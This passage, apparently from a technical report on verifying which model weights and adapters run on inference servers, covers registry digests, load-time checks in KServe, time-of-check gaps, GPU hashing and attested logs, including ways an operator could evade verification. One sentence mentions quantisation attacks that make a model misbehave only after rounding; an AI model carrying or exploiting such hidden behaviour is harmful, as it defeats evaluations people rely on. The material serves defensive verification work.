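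Sharding and repackaging don't change the weights, so a better choice of what to hash would solve much of that problem. If a registry stored a digest for each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights), computed in a standard byte order, the model would keep its identity when it moved to another file format. Slices could have their own digests in the tree. Sigstore mentions tensors as a possible unit, but version 1.1.1 hashes only whole files or parts of files.

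Quantising a model changes its weights, and therefore its digest. One option is to list the digest of every derivative in the registry, so that a machine only has to check whether its files match an entry. But the list can become long. If operators use four precisions, three ways of dividing a model among accelerators and five versions of a compiler, each base model has 60 variants. For the 86 base models in Alibaba's records, that makes 5,160 entries, and every new compiler version adds another 1,032. Someone must also confirm that each derivative came from the approved model.

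The alternative is to approve the conversion program. The registry records the program's digest and the settings it may use. Each run produces a signed statement that program P, with settings S, read the approved model with root M and wrote files with root D. A machine accepts D if the statement is genuine and P, S and M are all in the registry, so no authority has to see D in advance.

A verifier can test such a statement by repeating the conversion. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the verifier needs only a copy of the model and some computing time. The approach comes from reproducible builds in software, where independent parties compile the same source code and compare the results. The test fails if the program's arithmetic varies between chips, or if nobody recorded the software version and settings. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* counts how often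 that record is missing for models in GGUF, a common file format for quantised weights. The verifier also needs access to the weights, which a company may refuse to give a foreign inspector.

Running the conversion inside a TEE avoids that disclosure, because the verifier can rely on an attestation of the program, its input and its result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* uses this kind of attestation for the cases that rebuilding doesn't cover. The verifier then has to trust the chip's manufacturer again.

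Both methods depend on an approved program with tightly limited functions. A quantiser that accepts arbitrary calibration data to guide its rounding lets the operator influence the result, and a merging program that accepts any adapter would turn an unapproved adapter into weights that appear legitimate. Every input therefore needs its own approval. Even a correctly performed conversion can change a model's behaviour. Researchers have studied quantisation attacks, in which a model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after rounding, so an evaluation of the original may not hold for the quantised copy.

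Merging an adapter into a base model and later subtracting it can change the base model's weights through rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 1 + 0.003 rounds to 1 because the next number the format can represent is about 1.008. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996. If the engine kept no clean copy, the base model would no longer match its approved digest, even though the operator had done nothing wrong. An entry that permits merging should therefore also require the engine to restore the base from a clean copy.

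It seems sensible to list the few derivatives that many operators share, such as a developer's official 8-bit release, and to use approved programs for layouts peculiar to one cluster. With either method, a derivative's entry needs a link to its parent. In an individual draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, which is not an adopted standard, Sharif objects that the usual formats for recording a model's ancestry lack cryptographic proof. The draft proposes a single verifiable chain from training data through fine-tuning and quantisation to the model's output.

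### Rules for combinations of adapters

A customer of an image generator may want one adapter for a character and another for a drawing style. With several adapters, the effective matrix is

W′ = W + s₁(α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + s₂(α₂/r₂)B₂A₂ + …

where s₁ and s₂ are the scales that the request sets. The 874 adapters in Alibaba's records could form 381,501 different pairs and about 111 million sets of three. For sets of six, the most that the service loaded for one image, the figure is some 609 trillion. If a registry recognised only ten scale settings per adapter, the pairs alone would need 38 million entries. Real scales vary continuously, so no list could be complete.

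Customers use very few of these combinations. Only 1,090 of the processing records involved more than one adapter, and Zhang and colleagues found that in 85.8% of those, every pair recurred in the data. A registry listing only the recurring pairs would have refused about 155 records over the 24 days. But its operator would have had to predict the pairs in advance, and the list would still have left out scale.

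A rule can cover combinations that nobody has tried yet. It would set the permitted base models, the maximum number of adapters and a range for each scale, and the serving engine would compare every request with it. Alibaba's figures give some idea of what different limits would cost:

- A maximum of three adapters would have excluded 59 records, and a maximum of two would have excluded 336.
- Of the 874 adapters, 78.7% appeared with only one base model, but five appeared with 18 or more. An entry therefore needs room for a list of bases.
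- In 9.4% of the records with several adapters, the adapters did not all share the same most frequent base. A rule that tied each adapter to its usual base would have refused at least some of these roughly 100 records.

Such a rule limits what customers can combine, but it can't establish how each combination behaves. The adapters' changes to a matrix add up, but the model as a whole is not linear, so their combined effect on the output is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Two adapters that passed evaluation separately may behave in ways together that neither did alone. An authority could test a sample of combinations at the highest permitted scales, or allow combinations only for low-risk kinds of adapter. For language models used in sensitive work, it might allow only one adapter at a time, since the case for combining them there is weaker.

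### Adapters that are not LoRA

An entry with fields for rank and α assumes LoRA. Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Scute*, describe a research system that serves four other types alongside it, and two of them need quite different entries. An (IA)³ adapter has no A or B matrices. It owns only vectors, which multiply some of the base model's internal results number by number. VeRA uses one pair of random matrices, A and B, for all its adapters, and trains just two small vectors, d and e, for each layer:

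y = W · x + c · e ⊙ (B · (d ⊙ (A · x)))

Here c is a constant and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. One customer's file may therefore be only a few megabytes. Its digest covers the vectors but not the two shared matrices, so the entry also needs a digest for that pair. In one test, Walker and Baraniuk served 1,024 customers' adapters, half of them VeRA, on a single GPU. A change to the shared matrices would have altered all 512 VeRA adapters without changing any customer's file.

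The PEFT library can also save a VeRA adapter without the shared matrices, storing only a random seed to regenerate them. A registry should require a digest of the matrices themselves, because the same seed may not produce the same numbers on every system.

DoRA, another variant, rescales each column of the adapted matrix to a learned size. Scute calculates the scaling factors from the base weights when it loads the adapter, so the same DoRA file gives different factors on different base models. The base model's digest therefore matters even more for DoRA than for LoRA.

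Walker and Baraniuk report that current releases of vLLM and SGLang refuse adapters of these other types. An operator can convert them to LoRA, but the result is often only an approximation. When the researchers converted (IA)³ adapters to rank-64 LoRA without the customer's data, accuracy fell by up to 23.2 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 points when they used data from the customer's own task. Because a converted adapter can differ noticeably from the one an authority approved, it should have its own entry.

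Scute instead rewrites each adapter into a common form that extends LoRA. Its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the PEFT library's on every task, but the tensors in memory no longer match the original file. Ordinary serving also alters adapters, though less, because vLLM pads small ones with zeros to match the largest rank the engine serves. To identify an adapter in accelerator memory, a registry must also approve this rewriting step or specify its exact output.

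The order of adapters can also matter. Suppose the base model produces 10, a LoRA adapter adds 2 and an (IA)³ adapter multiplies by 1.5. Applying LoRA first gives 18, while applying (IA)³ first gives 17. Order doesn't matter for LoRA adapters that are added together, as in the formula for W′, but a rule that allows mixed types has to state the order.

### A complete entry

Suppose the law firm's contract adapter runs on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model has 28 layers, and the adapter changes seven matrices in each. The adapter stores two tensors, A and B, for each matrix, which makes 392 tensors in total. At rank 16 they hold about 10.1 million numbers, or 20 megabytes at two bytes each. The limits and shortened digests below are invented.

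| Field | Example value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Root 7c1e…04, over weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template | Using the adapter with another model, or with altered supporting files |
| Adapter files | Root b25f…9a, over the weights and the adapter's configuration | Changing A, B or α |
| Method and structure | LoRA, rank 16, α = 32, multiplier 2, 392 tensors | Loading a different type, or leaving out part of the adapter |
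| Precision | bfloat16, or 8-bit through conversion program e810…c7 | Unapproved rounding |
| Merging | Allowed, with the base restored from a clean copy | Drift in the base weights |
| Request scale | 0 to 1 | Making the adapter stronger than the version the authority tested |
| Combination | At most one other adapter, from an approved list of writing styles, with scales totalling no more than 1.5 | Untested combinations |
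| Approval | Date, status and the authority's signature | Entries that the operator wrote itself |

The authority puts these fields in a fixed order, hashes them into a 32-byte digest and signs it. A ledger can then record that digest to identify the adapter and everything that goes with it. If somebody changes α to 320, the adapter's root no longer matches and the server refuses the files.

A request can set the scale to 1.2, or exceed the limit of 1.5 by using the contract adapter at 1.0 with a style adapter at 0.7, without changing any file. A check that runs only when files load would miss both, so the serving engine has to enforce these two fields on every request.

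## Checking a model or adapter when it is loaded

The law firm's registry entry has no effect until a program on the server compares it with the files about to be used. Weights pass through several programs on their way from storage to an accelerator, and some of those programs handle only the model's name or address. A check in one of these can approve the name while different weights are loaded into memory.

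Many operators run their clusters on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts, stops and places programs across servers. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines where a digest check could go in KServe, a widely used platform for serving models on Kubernetes. Kliukovkin, an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, wrote some of the code and the security proposal that the paper evaluates.

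### Four places for a check

The earliest place to check a model or adapter is the Kubernetes admission controller, which reads each request to start a pod (a group of programs that run together on one server) and can refuse it. The name is confusing because admission of an adapter means the first check of its files on a machine, and no weights have arrived at this point. The request usually gives a storage address, such as a folder in a cloud bucket, and whoever controls the folder can replace its contents after the controller has approved the address. As Kliukovkin points out, looking up the digest during approval doesn't solve this problem, because the download happens later.

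The controller can do more if the operator packages the model as a container image, the format in which Kubernetes distributes software. A reference to an image can include its digest, and the software that fetches images stores them by digest, so the controller can approve the reference and rely on that software to deliver matching content. Two of KServe's four ways of delivering a model work like this, although current admission tools need extra configuration to read some of the references. In the other two, a helper program fetches the files after the controller has decided. Kliukovkin describes loose files in cloud storage or on a model hub as the prevailing pattern.

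That helper, which KServe calls the storage initializer, is the second place for a check. It runs before the model server starts and handles every byte of a model that arrives as loose files, so it can hash the files and stop the pod from starting.

Sigstore offers a tool that adds a similar step to a pod. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the operator puts the model and its signature somewhere the cluster can mount as a file system. Kliukovkin notes that the tool checks files only after something else has delivered them, and that it cannot require a particular digest. A registry needs the exact digest, but the tool accepts any model with a valid signature from the right identity, which would include an outdated version or a different model by the same developer.

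Neither of these checks covers an adapter that Nvidia's Dynamo or vLLM loads while the model server is running, so the model server itself, or a program that supplies all its files, has to check adapters. vLLM disables loading adapters at runtime by default, and its documentation warns against using the feature in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

In Wang and colleagues' vLLM-based system, the server reads the adapter from disk into host memory, slices it for the accelerators and copies the slices across. The best time to hash the adapter is after the read and before the slicing, while its bytes still match the file in the registry. Wang and colleagues found that reading from disk was slow and copying to the GPU was fast, so hashing at this point would lengthen an already slow step.

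The last place to check a model or adapter is on the accelerator. Nvidia's GPUDirect technology can move weights from storage, or from another server's GPU, into GPU memory without sending them through the host processor. LoRAServe's transfers between servers also put adapters directly into GPU memory. If no program on the host handles the bytes, code on the GPU has to hash them.

### Hashing during the download

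Kliukovkin proposes a check in KServe's storage initializer. The service's description would state the digest of the model's manifest, and the initializer would compare it with what it downloads. In the strict mode, the pod would not start if the digest was wrong, the signature file was missing or the checking program crashed. The last two conditions matter because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature. A second mode would warn and start the pod anyway, which Kliukovkin recommends only as a temporary step while operators convert existing services.

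The proposal was still under review when he published the study in July 2026, and KServe had not adopted it. He measured how long the hashing would take on one rented server with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk limited to 125 mebibytes (about 131 megabytes) per second. His test files were as large as the 16-bit weights of models with one, seven and 70 billion parameters. They consisted almost entirely of random data, which takes as long to hash as real weights.

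| Method | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash each piece as it arrives | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hash in a separate pass | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1% for the 14- and 140-gigabyte files. Hashing in a separate pass added 7% to the time for the 14-gigabyte file and 53% for the 140-gigabyte file. Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from the 2-gigabyte results, because the download times varied by more than the effect he was trying to measure.

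The 53% figure reflects the speed of the disk more than the speed of SHA-256. The 140-gigabyte file was too large for the server's memory, so the separate pass had to read it from disk again. That took an extra 1,186 seconds, which works out to about 118 megabytes per second, close to the disk's limit. The 14-gigabyte file fitted in memory and took an extra 13.3 seconds, so its rate of about one gigabyte per second is a better guide to how fast the processor can hash.

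Hashing during the download adds so little time because the processor spends most of the download waiting for data. The 140-gigabyte download ran at about 63 megabytes per second. On a cluster that reads weights from fast local disks at several gigabytes per second, a single SHA-256 calculation could be slower than the disks. Splitting the file into pieces and combining their digests in a Merkle tree would help, because several processor cores could then work at once. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check signatures, which may involve contacting an outside service.

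Caching removes the download. With a 140-gigabyte image already stored on the server, KServe was ready to answer in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes when it had to download the model again. Hashing the cached copy at one gigabyte per second would add 140 seconds to each start, so the operator would much prefer to keep a record that the copy had passed the hash check. Kliukovkin says such a record must refer to the model's digest and never to its address, and somebody must also make sure that the cached copy cannot change.

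### The gap between checking a file and using it

Suppose a server hashes the law firm's adapter and finds the approved digest, b25f…9a. It then tells the inference engine to load the adapter from the same location on disk, and the engine opens the file again. If somebody has replaced the file in the meantime, the engine loads the replacement, but the log still records a successful check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gap may last only milliseconds, but a person with control of the machine can time the replacement to fall within it.

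Kliukovkin acknowledges a gap in his design. The initializer checks the model once and puts it on a storage volume shared by all the programs in the pod. The model server can only read the volume, but another program in the pod, or an administrator with access to it, might be able to write to it. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, the initializer doesn't run again, so the server reloads the files without a new check.

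He handles this by trusting the server, its administrators and the other programs in the pod. That is reasonable for a company that wants to keep outsiders from tampering with its models. Under an agreement between states, though, the operator controls the administrators and might itself cheat. The same check would need to run in software that the operator could not alter without the verifier noticing.

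Spoczynski and Melara describe a similar gap between the host processor and the GPU. If the processor hashes the weights and then sends them over PCIe, someone with access to that connection or to GPU memory could change them before the GPU uses them. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead. However, their example of a verified loader for PyTorch has a simpler gap. It hashes the model file and then passes the file's path to PyTorch, which opens the file again, so the file could be changed after it is hashed and before it is loaded.

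To close the gap on disk, the operator can put the files where nothing can change them, or the loader can keep the bytes it has checked and never reread the file.

### A loader that keeps the checked bytes

Li, Ma and Yan tested both remedies in their service for private adapters, published in November 2026. The service runs in a trust domain, a virtual machine that Intel's TDX technology isolates from the cloud company's own software. The owner supplies the adapter in encrypted form and releases the key only after verifying the service. The loader then works as follows:

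1. It checks that the file names match the approved manifest exactly, with none missing and none added.
2. It reads each file into memory once and compares the digest of those bytes with the manifest.
3. It builds the engine's tensors from the same bytes and checks the digest of the finished weight tensor.
4. It decrypts the adapter in memory and checks its structure and scale, without writing readable weights to an ordinary file.

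The researchers built a control loader that made the same digest checks but gave the engine the file's path. When they left the files alone, the two loaders produced identical outputs in all 180 pairs of runs. Replacing the base model's weights after the check but before the engine loaded them changed all 180 outputs from the control and none of the 180 from the loader that kept the bytes it had checked. When they replaced the file before the check, both loaders refused it in all 24 attempts.

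The researchers' other remedy, putting the files in a read-only system image, also worked. Both loaders again gave identical outputs, this time in 144 pairs, and all 24 attempts by the service's own user account to write to the files failed. An operator whose files are on a truly read-only volume can therefore keep an ordinary loader. A commercial cluster that downloads adapters all day needs some writable storage, so keeping the checked bytes makes more sense there.

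The digest does not show that the engine is using the adapter at the approved strength, or at all. An engine could load the right file and multiply its effect by zero. Li, Ma and Yan tested for this by running 48 requests three times in each of three modes: with the adapter at its approved multiplier of 2, with no adapter, and with the adapter loaded at a scale of zero. The approved setting gave a different output from the other two modes in all 144 comparisons, and the outputs of those two modes always matched each other. The checker also rejected all 36 deliberate changes to the adapter's structure or settings.

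An outside party couldn't run quite the same test without access to the different modes. The researchers built those modes into separate research images, and the image intended for service has no command to switch the adapter off. Leaving out such commands is a useful principle for a verified loader, since nobody then has to monitor their use.

Li, Ma and Yan also checked whether their protections changed the model's answers. The adapter extracts booking details from conversations about hotels and restaurants. They ran 400 of these conversations through the protected service and through a plain version of the same inference code, both inside the trust domain, and got identical tokens for all 400. On an Nvidia GPU, using a different numerical precision, only 310 of the 400 outputs matched those from the processor, although the share of fully correct answers was similar, at 62% and 60%. A verifier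 trying to identify the adapter from its answers alone could easily mistake such differences for a change of weights.

Over 12 separate starts of the trust domain, the protected service took 0.94% longer per request than plain inference (95% confidence interval 0.64% to 1.26%). Most of the extra time went on communication and scheduling. Both versions ran inside TDX, so this figure does not include the overhead of TDX.

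Keeping the checked bytes had no clear effect on loading time. The median was 6.17 seconds with the new loader and 5.62 seconds with the control. In the paired comparison, the new loader was an estimated 8% or so slower, with an uncertainty range from 10% faster to 30% slower. Both loaders hashed the files, so this comparison does not measure how much time hashing adds.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small service. It ran the base model Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, on eight virtual processors without a GPU. It handled one request at a time and used one fixed adapter. Once that adapter was ready, the service refused to load any other, whereas a commercial cluster loads adapters all day. Li, Ma and Yan leave switching between adapters to future work. The cloud platform also reported that its security software was out of date, so the researchers had to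 relax their own policy to accept it.

### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that hashes a model after it has reached GPU memory. Each step of ordinary SHA-256 depends on the one before, so a GPU's thousands of parallel threads are of little use. Sentry instead has each thread hash one 8,192-byte block of the weights, then combines the digests in a Merkle tree.

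Models rarely occupy one continuous stretch of GPU memory, because PyTorch puts each tensor wherever there is room. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing a model stored like this. Copying all the tensors into one continuous block was simple but needed as much spare memory as the model itself. Hashing each tensor separately used little memory but was usually slowest, particularly for a model with 932 small layers. The best method overall gave the GPU a table of where each tensor was and hashed all their blocks together. For GPT2-XL, which takes up 8.6 gigabytes, this method needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

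The in-place method also seems best for adapters, which consist of many small tensors (the law firm's adapter has 392). An engine that scatters adapters across memory pages, as S-LoRA does, would need a longer table that lists the page addresses in the right order.

In Gan and Ghodsi's headline result, an Nvidia RTX A6000 hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function, 269 times faster than a computer with a 64-core AMD Threadripper processor. They say the processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If both figures refer to SHA-3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second and processed roughly 90 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a GPU holding 70 gigabytes of a base model could check all of it in under a second.

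The advantage is smaller for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. The largest speed-up for SHA-256 was 52.4 times, again for GPT2-XL, on an Nvidia A100. For the smaller GPT2 model, which is about one gigabyte, the in-place method was only 11 times faster than the processor. Gan and Ghodsi did not test a 100-megabyte adapter, which is smaller still.

This method's digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file, so a registry that used the method would have to store a digest computed in the same way, with the same block size and tensor order. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four Nvidia GPU models, and a CPU can reproduce them more slowly. Sentry does not yet support other manufacturers' GPUs.

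Sentry also assumes that its operator is honest. It protects users from a model that somebody altered before it reached their GPU. A dishonest operator could deceive a verifier by running Sentry on the approved model and then serving another one. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that a TEE on the GPU could relax this assumption.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs proposed a similar system in October 2025, with SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs written mainly for Intel GPUs. They say it cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean more than a terabyte per second. They base these claims on the high memory bandwidth of GPUs and do not report a measured throughput for a named chip. Moving 100 gigabytes to the GPU over the PCIe link they describe, at 32 gigabytes per second, would take about three seconds, and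 the hash could not finish before then. Their design relies on a coming Intel technology to connect the GPU to a trust domain, and they list hardware attestation as a future capability.

### The cost of a check on every swap

The published figures for hashing differ widely, partly because the hash functions and processors differ.

| Hardware | What it hashed | Approximate speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
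| Intel Xeon Platinum 8375C | 14 GB file, SHA-256 | 1 GB/s | Extra time measured by Kliukovkin |
| Unspecified processor | 10,000 models of 50 GB, SHA-256 | 1.4–2.8 GB/s | Spoczynski and Melara's estimate of 50 to 100 hours |
| AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX | 8.6 GB model, slowest function | 0.33 GB/s | Gan and Ghodsi's figure of 26 seconds |
| Nvidia RTX A6000 | 8.6 GB model, probably SHA-3 | 90 GB/s | The same 26 seconds divided by 269 |

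Two gigabytes per second is a reasonable assumption for SHA-256 on one processor core, though Kliukovkin's server ran at half that speed. At two gigabytes per second, a 100-megabyte adapter takes 50 milliseconds to hash. Ni and colleagues measured 28–45 milliseconds to load a rank-64 adapter of about that size from host memory. Hashing it on every swap would bring the total to 78–95 milliseconds, or 2.1–2.8 times the load time alone. At one gigabyte per second, the total would be 128–145 milliseconds.

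Hashing would slow a well-tuned server more in relative terms. A 32-gigabyte-per-second link can copy 100 megabytes in about three milliseconds, so the hash would take 16 times as long as the copy.

Hashing takes little computing power. S-LoRA completed 7.61 requests per second with 2,000 adapters. At that rate, if every request needed a swap and a 50-millisecond hash, hashing would keep one processor core busy 38% of the time. The problem is that the customer must wait for the hash before the first word of the reply appears.

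How much the hashing delay matters depends on the service. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a system in which a language model chooses among specialised adapters. It reports that switching adapters took less than one millisecond and an average reply took 3.49 seconds. A 50-millisecond hash would take more than 50 times as long as the switch but add only 1.4% to the reply time. Zhang and colleagues found that loading an adapter in Alibaba's image service took 4.4 seconds on average. Hashing 100 megabytes at one gigabyte per second would add about 2% to that. Customers of a fast chat service would be more likely to notice the delay.

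An operator could spare customers some of the delay by hashing adapters before customers ask for them. In Ni and colleagues' tests, prefetching reduced the average loading time from 45 milliseconds in vLLM to eight. Their forecasts were right 86% of the time overall, but only 70% to 78% on weekend evenings. Customers would still have to wait when the system failed to predict their adapters.

It is simpler to hash each adapter once, when it first enters host memory, and keep that copy unchanged. Hashing 2,000 adapters of 100 megabytes each would take one core 100 seconds in total, and several cores could share the work. For each later swap, the loader would look up the adapter in a table of digests that have passed and confirm that it is still on the allowlist. The digests fill only 64 kilobytes, so a lookup takes a negligible fraction of a two-millisecond copy.

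The case for checking once is stronger for large adapters. A two-gigabyte adapter, the size in Jaiswal and colleagues' example, would take a second to hash at every swap. One core could check all 500 adapters in that example once in a little over eight minutes.

This arrangement depends on the checked copy staying unchanged. The loader must be the only program that can write to that copy, and it must load the adapter onto the GPU from the copy, never from the original file. The arrangement also assumes that nothing else can write to the adapter or the base model once they are in GPU memory.

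## Attesting to an outside verifier what was loaded

The loader keeps its table of checked digests in the memory of a server that the operator owns. A verifier in another country needs evidence that the agreed version of the loader was running and that the table is genuine. Attestation can provide this evidence if each program hashes the next one before handing over control.

### From the boot software to the weights

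Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the standard start of such a chain, known as measured boot. For the law firm's adapter, the whole chain could run as follows:

1. The server powers on. Code fixed in the processor loads the firmware, and later stages load the operating system. The digest of each stage goes into a protected register.
2. The operating system starts the verified loader, whose digest also goes into a register.
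3. The loader reads the adapter's files, computes their root, b25f…9a, and finds it on the allowlist.
4. The loader adds that root to a register, or to a short field that software may fill in.
5. The processor signs the registers and the field. Engineers call this signed statement a quote.

The verifier checks the signature and compares the registers with the values it expects. It must therefore know the loader's correct digest and trust what the loader does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design for keeping weights and customers' data secret during inference, gives three ways to confirm that a compiled program matches its source code. The most direct is a reproducible build, which would let two rival governments each compile the loader and check it. The others are to analyse the compiled program or to rely on a version that a third party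 has built and vouched for.

The digest of the weights comes from software in step 3, and the hardware only signs what the software recorded. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a research system that lets regulators monitor AI agents before release. The paper explains that a quote from Intel's TDX covers the virtual machine's state at launch, including its operating-system kernel. The quote doesn't cover weights loaded later unless the measured software records them.

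Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own attestation chain. According to Gloria Z, each chip has an identity that generates a signing key, and a protected part of the chip measures the firmware. Aarne (2025) similarly says in the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that such evidence shows the chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. On these accounts, neither the Intel nor the Nvidia evidence includes a digest of the weights by default.

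Duddu and colleagues point out a related gap in their system, KNOX. It works out a new set of restrictions for each user's request, but the TDX quote cannot show that the operating system installed them. They suggest adding the installed restrictions to a register but leave this for later work. An allowlist that a server downloads after starting has the same problem, so the loader has to record the list's root as well as the weights.

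The chain of attestation must also include the GPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes a service in which attested software checks the GPU's evidence and starts the model server only if the check succeeds. An outside party can then examine one quote and rely on that software for the rest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which would then have to do the hashing. That design does not cover the links between accelerators, although the largest models are spread across many accelerators.

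### A running log

A register holds one digest, but a server loads many models. The hardware therefore lets software extend a register without ever overwriting it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(event))

Suppose the register starts at R₀ and the loader records four events, e₁ to e₄. The digests and numbers are invented.

| Event | Register afterwards |
|---|---|
| e₁: loader starts, boot number 57 | R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(e₁)) |
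| e₂: allowlist 412 takes effect, root a90d…3e | R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(e₂)) |
| e₃: loader admits base model 7c1e…04 | R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(e₃)) |
| e₄: loader admits adapter b25f…9a | R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ H(e₄)) |

The server sends the verifier the four events and a quote that contains R₄. To replay the log, the verifier starts from R₀, repeats the calculations and compares its result with R₄. It also tracks which allowlist was in force, so it can look up the base model and the adapter in list 412.

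If the operator deletes e₃, the verifier's calculation ends at H(R₂ ‖ H(e₄)), which doesn't match the quote. Changing or reordering events also causes a mismatch. But an operator could hide the adapter load by sending only the first three events with an old but genuine quote from just before the load, when R₃ was the correct value. The verifier therefore needs a way to tell that a quote is recent.

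KNOX hashes an agent's actions with a similar formula that includes each action's position in the sequence. Duddu and colleagues warn that the final value proves nothing on its own, because anyone can compute a consistent chain for invented events. It becomes evidence when attested software builds the chain and the hardware signs the result.

The order of recording and loading matters too. If the loader puts a model into memory and the server crashes before the loader records it, the log will be incomplete. CORDE, a system by Shiina and colleagues that logs every piece of a customer's data leaving a protected service, handles the same problem by sending nothing until a separate ledger has confirmed the record. A verified loader could follow the same rule by extending the register before it allows any request to use the weights.

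### Every swap, every admission or only exceptions

A cluster of 200 servers, each making one swap per second, makes 17.28 million swaps a day. Customers might create a thousand new adapters in that time, so there would be far fewer new digests than swaps.

The most thorough design attests every swap. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, a hardware quote took about four milliseconds, twice as long as Punica needed to copy an adapter to the GPU. They therefore had the protected virtual machine generate a signing key at start-up and certified the key with one hardware quote. Each later signature took about 0.1 milliseconds, or 5% of the copying time.

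Storage is manageable as well. At 40 bytes per swap, the cluster would produce 691 megabytes a day, or about 3.5 megabytes per server. Waiting for a central ledger would be a bigger burden. CORDE's ledger, which runs on three small protected machines, handled about 880 records a second in Shiina and colleagues' tests, well above the 200 this cluster would send. But each record took 43 milliseconds on average to commit in their test with an AI agent. Waiting that long before every swap would take more than 20 times as long as the copy itself.

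A server can avoid the wait by keeping the swap records itself and signing a Merkle root of them every hour. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses such trees to cover several parties' results with a single hardware signature. One server makes 3,600 swap records an hour, and proving that any one of them is in the tree takes 12 digests, or 384 bytes. The verifier could ask for a random sample of the records.

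So the swap log takes few resources to keep, but it contains little useful evidence. If the loader has kept an adapter unchanged since admitting it, the verifier learns almost nothing new from a record of its thousandth copy to the GPU. The log would also reveal when each customer's adapter was in use, which a company might not want a foreign inspector to know.

Attesting each admission gives a much shorter record. If each of the thousand new adapters goes to three servers, the loaders write 3,000 entries, or 120 kilobytes a day, plus more when the scheduler moves older adapters. If the loaders also record when they delete an adapter from host memory, the verifier knows which models each server could have used at any given time. An authority that later discovers a dangerous adapter can identify every server that held it.

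Key management could provide a second record of admissions. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, weights stay encrypted in storage, and a key service releases the decryption key only to software that has attested to its identity. They recommend logging these releases to help trace illicit use. This log could confirm the loader's log if someone other than the operator ran the key service, but it would not be an independent check if one company owned the model and ran the cluster.

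The leanest design attests the loader and the root of its current allowlist, then reports only exceptions, such as a file whose digest is not on the list. Hourly quotes from every server total 4,800 a day. An empty report, however, could mean either that there were no exceptions or that someone withheld them. CORDE's solution would transfer easily. Its ledger numbers each customer's records consecutively and signs the latest number, so a reader can check that none is missing. A loader could likewise include its exception count in every quote, even when the count is zero.

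| What the server reports, besides hourly quotes | Records a day in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every swap | 17.28 million | Exposes customers' demand and adds little evidence |
| Every admission | 3,000 or more | Does not show when a loaded model was in use |
| Exceptions only | Few, in normal operation | Leaves no history if the loader proves faulty |

If a bug let unlisted adapters through from January until engineers discovered it in March, the exception reports for those months would be empty, because the loader would not have detected the error. A log of admissions might still contain the digests of those adapters. Since 3,000 short records add very little overhead, it makes sense to combine the last two designs by having the loader enforce the list, log every admission and put the end of that log in its hourly quote. The parties could add sampled swaps if they distrusted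 the loader's handling of host memory.

### Old lists, stale quotes and missing machines

Servers in a large cluster won't all receive a new allowlist at the same time. Each list therefore needs a version number and the authority's signature, and the loader should refuse any version older than the one it already has. The parties might let servers use the previous version for an hour after a new one appears. The log records each change of list, so the verifier can tell which version applied to each admission.

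A quote is fresh if it includes a random number, or nonce, that the verifier has just chosen. Duddu and He use a new nonce for every request, so an operator cannot replay an earlier answer. Regular challenges also let the verifier estimate when an admission happened without trusting the operator's clock. If the admission is missing from the log at two o'clock and present at three, it happened in between.

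An operator might use one compliant server to answer challenges meant for another. The manufacturer's certificates identify individual chips, so a verifier with an inventory of the cluster can require an answer from each chip. This check fails if somebody extracts a chip's key through a physical attack, which Duddu and colleagues leave out of scope.

The operator of a central ledger can also mislead readers by writing records to one ledger and showing them another, which Shiina and colleagues describe as a "split view". Both ledgers could run the correct software and pass attestation. In CORDE, each ledger generates its own key pair, and the inference service is tied to one ledger's public key from the start. Users check that the service and the records they read have the same key. A verifier could require every loader in a cluster to be tied to a ledger's key in the same way.

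Restarts are harder to handle because a reboot resets the server's registers to their starting values and erases any log held only in memory. If the process crashes, KNOX loses the whole record of a run, including attestations in progress. If a consistent but unsigned record survives, the verifier treats it as part of an unfinished run. If a server sends a quote at 14:00 and crashes at 14:07, the verifier has no signed evidence of admissions in those seven minutes unless the loader had already sent them to a ledger.

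A bigger worry is that, before the machine returns, the operator could start different software, run a forbidden model for half an hour and then reboot into the verified loader, which would begin a new, valid log. Harack and colleagues propose a log kept in memory that survives a power cut, but it would help only if the operator's other software could not avoid writing to it.

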